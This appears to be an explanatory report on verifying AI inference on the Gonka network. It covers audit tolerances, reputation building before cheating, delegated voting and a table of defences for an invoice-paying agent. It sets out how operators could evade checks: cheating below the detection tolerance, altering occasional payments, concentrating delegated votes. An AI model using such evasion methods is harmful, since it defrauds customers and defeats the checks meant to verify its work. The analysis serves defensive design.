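An operator avoids removal if it fails fewer than about 10% of its checks. With a detection rate of 80% and no false alarms, it could cheat on roughly one request in eight indefinitely. At 10,000 requests a day, this would save it only about $5, but one customer in eight would get the wrong model.

The tolerance creates a bigger problem when cheats are hard to detect. A larger stake can normally make up for a low detection rate, but here an operator can cheat on every request without being removed, however large its stake, if each check detects the cheat less than 10% of the time. Tampering is even safer for the operator, who will never reach 32 failures by altering one payment a day.

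A lower tolerance would catch more cheats but also remove honest operators with unusual hardware. Gonka can't easily make exceptions for them because its blockchain doesn't verify hardware.

Brokers could help without proving fraud, because Gonka's public dashboard shows each operator's missed and invalid requests. If most operators fail 1% of their checks and one fails 9% every week, brokers can send that operator less work.

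### Building a reputation before cheating

In the whitepaper, an operator's audit rate falls as it completes honest epochs:

audit rate = 1 − 0.99 × min(epochs, 30)/30

Other operators check every reply from a newcomer at first, and the rate falls to 1% over the first 30 epochs. An operator gives half the fee for each checked reply to the checker, so newcomers earn half as much at first. An operator with $100 in daily fees would give up about $780 over those 30 epochs. If other operators catch it cheating, it goes back to having every reply checked and must give up the same amount again.

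This makes it pointless to build a reputation just to save on computing. After 30 honest epochs, an operator with 10,000 requests a day could cheat on all of them, but the live test would remove it after about 4,000, when it had saved $16. Building a reputation makes more sense for an operator that plans to steal payments, because once only one reply in 100 is checked, redirecting two $500 payments would more than cover the $780.

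### Models that few operators run

An operator can't check a model it doesn't run. In Gonka this mainly affects the daily contest, where operators vote on whether others' results for each model are genuine. Gonka's *Multi-Model PoC* gives operators who don't run a model three choices:

- Delegate their vote to an operator who runs it, which transfers about 5% of their voting weight to that operator.
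- Refuse to delegate, which costs about 10%.
- Do nothing, which can cost about 15%.

Gonka's *Kimi K2.6 Bootstrap* shows how this worked when the network added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Operators who didn't plan to run Kimi had to look up who did, decide whether they trusted any of those operators, and then delegate or refuse. The network dropped Kimi from the contest in September 2026, so the instructions no longer apply.

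The penalties encourage operators to delegate even to people they know little about, which makes it possible for a few operators to control the checking of a model. The operators running a new model directly had to hold at least 30% of the voting weight. In May, a proposal sought to lower this to 10% because operators found 30% hard to reach. Approving results still takes two-thirds of the votes, so most of them have to be delegated. If an operator with 2% of the voting weight received another 65% by delegation, it could approve its own inflated results. The rules allow but do not require a cap on this concentration.

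Concentrated votes caused an outage in July without any cheating. Two servers run by Gonka's guardians, who act as fallback voters, failed at the same time. One of them held a large share of the votes delegated for Kimi, so Kimi fell below the two-thirds threshold and the operators serving it dropped out of its group. Less than three weeks earlier, Gonka had recommended a guardian as a suitable delegate. It now advises against this and tells operators to spread their delegations.

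### Recorded attacks and penalties

The clearest recorded case of cheating on Gonka involved inflated claims of computing power. In July, Gonka announced that an operator was exploiting a flaw to inflate its voting weight by submitting replicated work in the contest, which would also have increased its rewards. Gonka released an emergency fix, then a permanent one in the next upgrade.

In October, the network added two more defences. New computing power earns rewards immediately but adds no votes until the operator has confirmed it for one epoch. Approved challengers can make an operator they suspect stop serving customers and run the contest at full capacity until the next regular one. The challenger puts up a payment, which the operator keeps if the operator passes.

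The announcements from May to November report several attacks but no slashing for a wrong reply. Such slashing may still have happened, because the volunteers who maintain the announcements page don't promise that it is complete. The blockchain records each slash as an event that anyone can look up by operator. Few such slashes were likely before August, because invalid replies sent through the new gateways didn't yet count towards penalties.

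Most of the known problems with penalties affect honest operators. One bug could have slashed operators for serving an established model alongside a new one. Another let a single bad reply remove an operator that had just returned to the network. The August settings also addressed a test that could remove operators after only a few failures early in an epoch. These fixes were needed, but only operators can vote on the rules, so they set the tolerance that protects them.

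### Matching the check to the value at stake

Gonka audits replies the same way whether they contain a joke or a payment instruction. A hybrid design can use lightweight checks for most requests and add stronger ones when a wrong reply would cause a large loss.

One such design, Optimistic TEE-Rollups, combines attested hardware (a TEE is a protected area of a chip), challenges and cryptographic proofs. The customer gets a provisional reply from an attested machine almost immediately, and others can then challenge it. Randomly selected replies also need a zero-knowledge proof, in case someone has broken the chip's protection.

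A customer can choose between a second operator and a proof by comparing their costs with the expected loss. Let V be the amount at risk, t the chance that the first operator will tamper with the reply, and r the chance that the second operator belongs to the same person. A second operator costs about $0.010 and is worth using if

t × (1 − r) × V > $0.010

Adding a proof, at $0.64 in the earlier example, makes sense if

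t × r × V > $0.64

If t is 1% and r is 10%, the customer should use a second operator for anything above about $1.10 and add a proof above $640. The value of t is unknown and probably rises with the amount at stake, so customers should estimate it cautiously.

The customer's own software can make this choice, since it can read the command, see the amount and order the extra check before paying.

### Choosing defences

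The audit costs in this table assume that the network checks 1% of replies.

| Cheat | Defences | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model or 4-bit copy | Audits using fingerprints or shared seeds; attested weights | 0.2–0.33% more computing; special chips for attestation | Hours or days for audits; none for attestation |
| Compressed cache or shortened context | Audits of longer texts; attested settings | Several thousand tokens per test | Days for audits; none for attestation |
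| Cheap model's text passed through the promised model | Audits using shared seeds | 0.2–0.33% more computing | Hours or days |
| Stored or copied replies | Fresh questions and seeds | Very little | Until the next test |
| Inflated token count | Customer recounts the tokens | Very little | None |
| Padded replies | Paired test prompts | About 40 requests | Minutes |
| Fake or double-counted hardware | Timed contests with surprise repeats; chip attestation | About ten minutes of computing a day, plus the repeats | Up to one epoch |
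| One altered payment | Second operator; complete proof | $0.01; about $0.64 | Seconds; a minute or two |
| Copied passwords | Attested hardware with encryption | Special chips | None, if the customer checks before sending |
| Checkers who skip the work | Committed evidence; planted errors | Extra messages and runs | Up to one epoch |

Suppose a cheap chat service charges one cent per request and handles 100,000 requests a day. A wrong reply may annoy a customer but rarely does much harm, so audits and withheld pay are enough. Checking 1% of replies costs between $1.60 and $2.60 a day, compared with $1,000 in fees.

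The service could use the strict threshold from the earlier Llama example, which detects 4-bit weights 95% of the time and has a false alarm rate of 0.02%. The service holds operators' pay for seven days and confiscates it after two failed checks in a week. An operator that normally serves 1,000 requests a day and switches to 4-bit weights for all of them would fail a second check after about 210 requests. It would have saved $0.84 and would lose about $70 in held pay. An honest operator of the same size would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a week's pay to false alarms, if its hardware behaves like the machines used to set the threshold.

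Newcomers need more checks because someone could create a key, cheat on 100 requests to save 40 cents and then stop. At a 1% audit rate, the chance of failing two checks is about 25%, so the expected loss is only 25 cents. Checking 10% of the first few hundred replies makes two failures almost certain. Proofs and second operators would cost too much for this service.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, which average $500. The company's software keeps the bank password out of the prompt. It also picks an attested machine and checks the hash of the model's weights before sending the machine an invoice.

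Before each payment, the software sends the same request to a second operator that has a different owner and, if possible, uses chips from a different manufacturer. It compares only the recipient and the amount in the two replies, because numerical noise could change the wording of honest replies. If either differs, the software holds the payment for an employee to review.

With the same values of t and r, and ignoring any protection from the attested hardware, the second operator reduces the expected loss from $5.00 to $0.50 per payment. A $0.64 proof would cost more than the remaining expected loss, but would be worth buying for payments above $640. FlashProve's prototype accepts only 1,024 tokens, so an employee would have to approve large payments whose invoices exceed that limit. The software should also have a daily limit for each recipient, or a dishonest operator could split one large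 payment into several small ones.

None of these checks helps if the invoice itself contains a fraudster's account number. Both operators could run the promised model correctly and return that number, and a proof would confirm only that the model ran correctly. The company's software should therefore pay only accounts that an employee has already approved.
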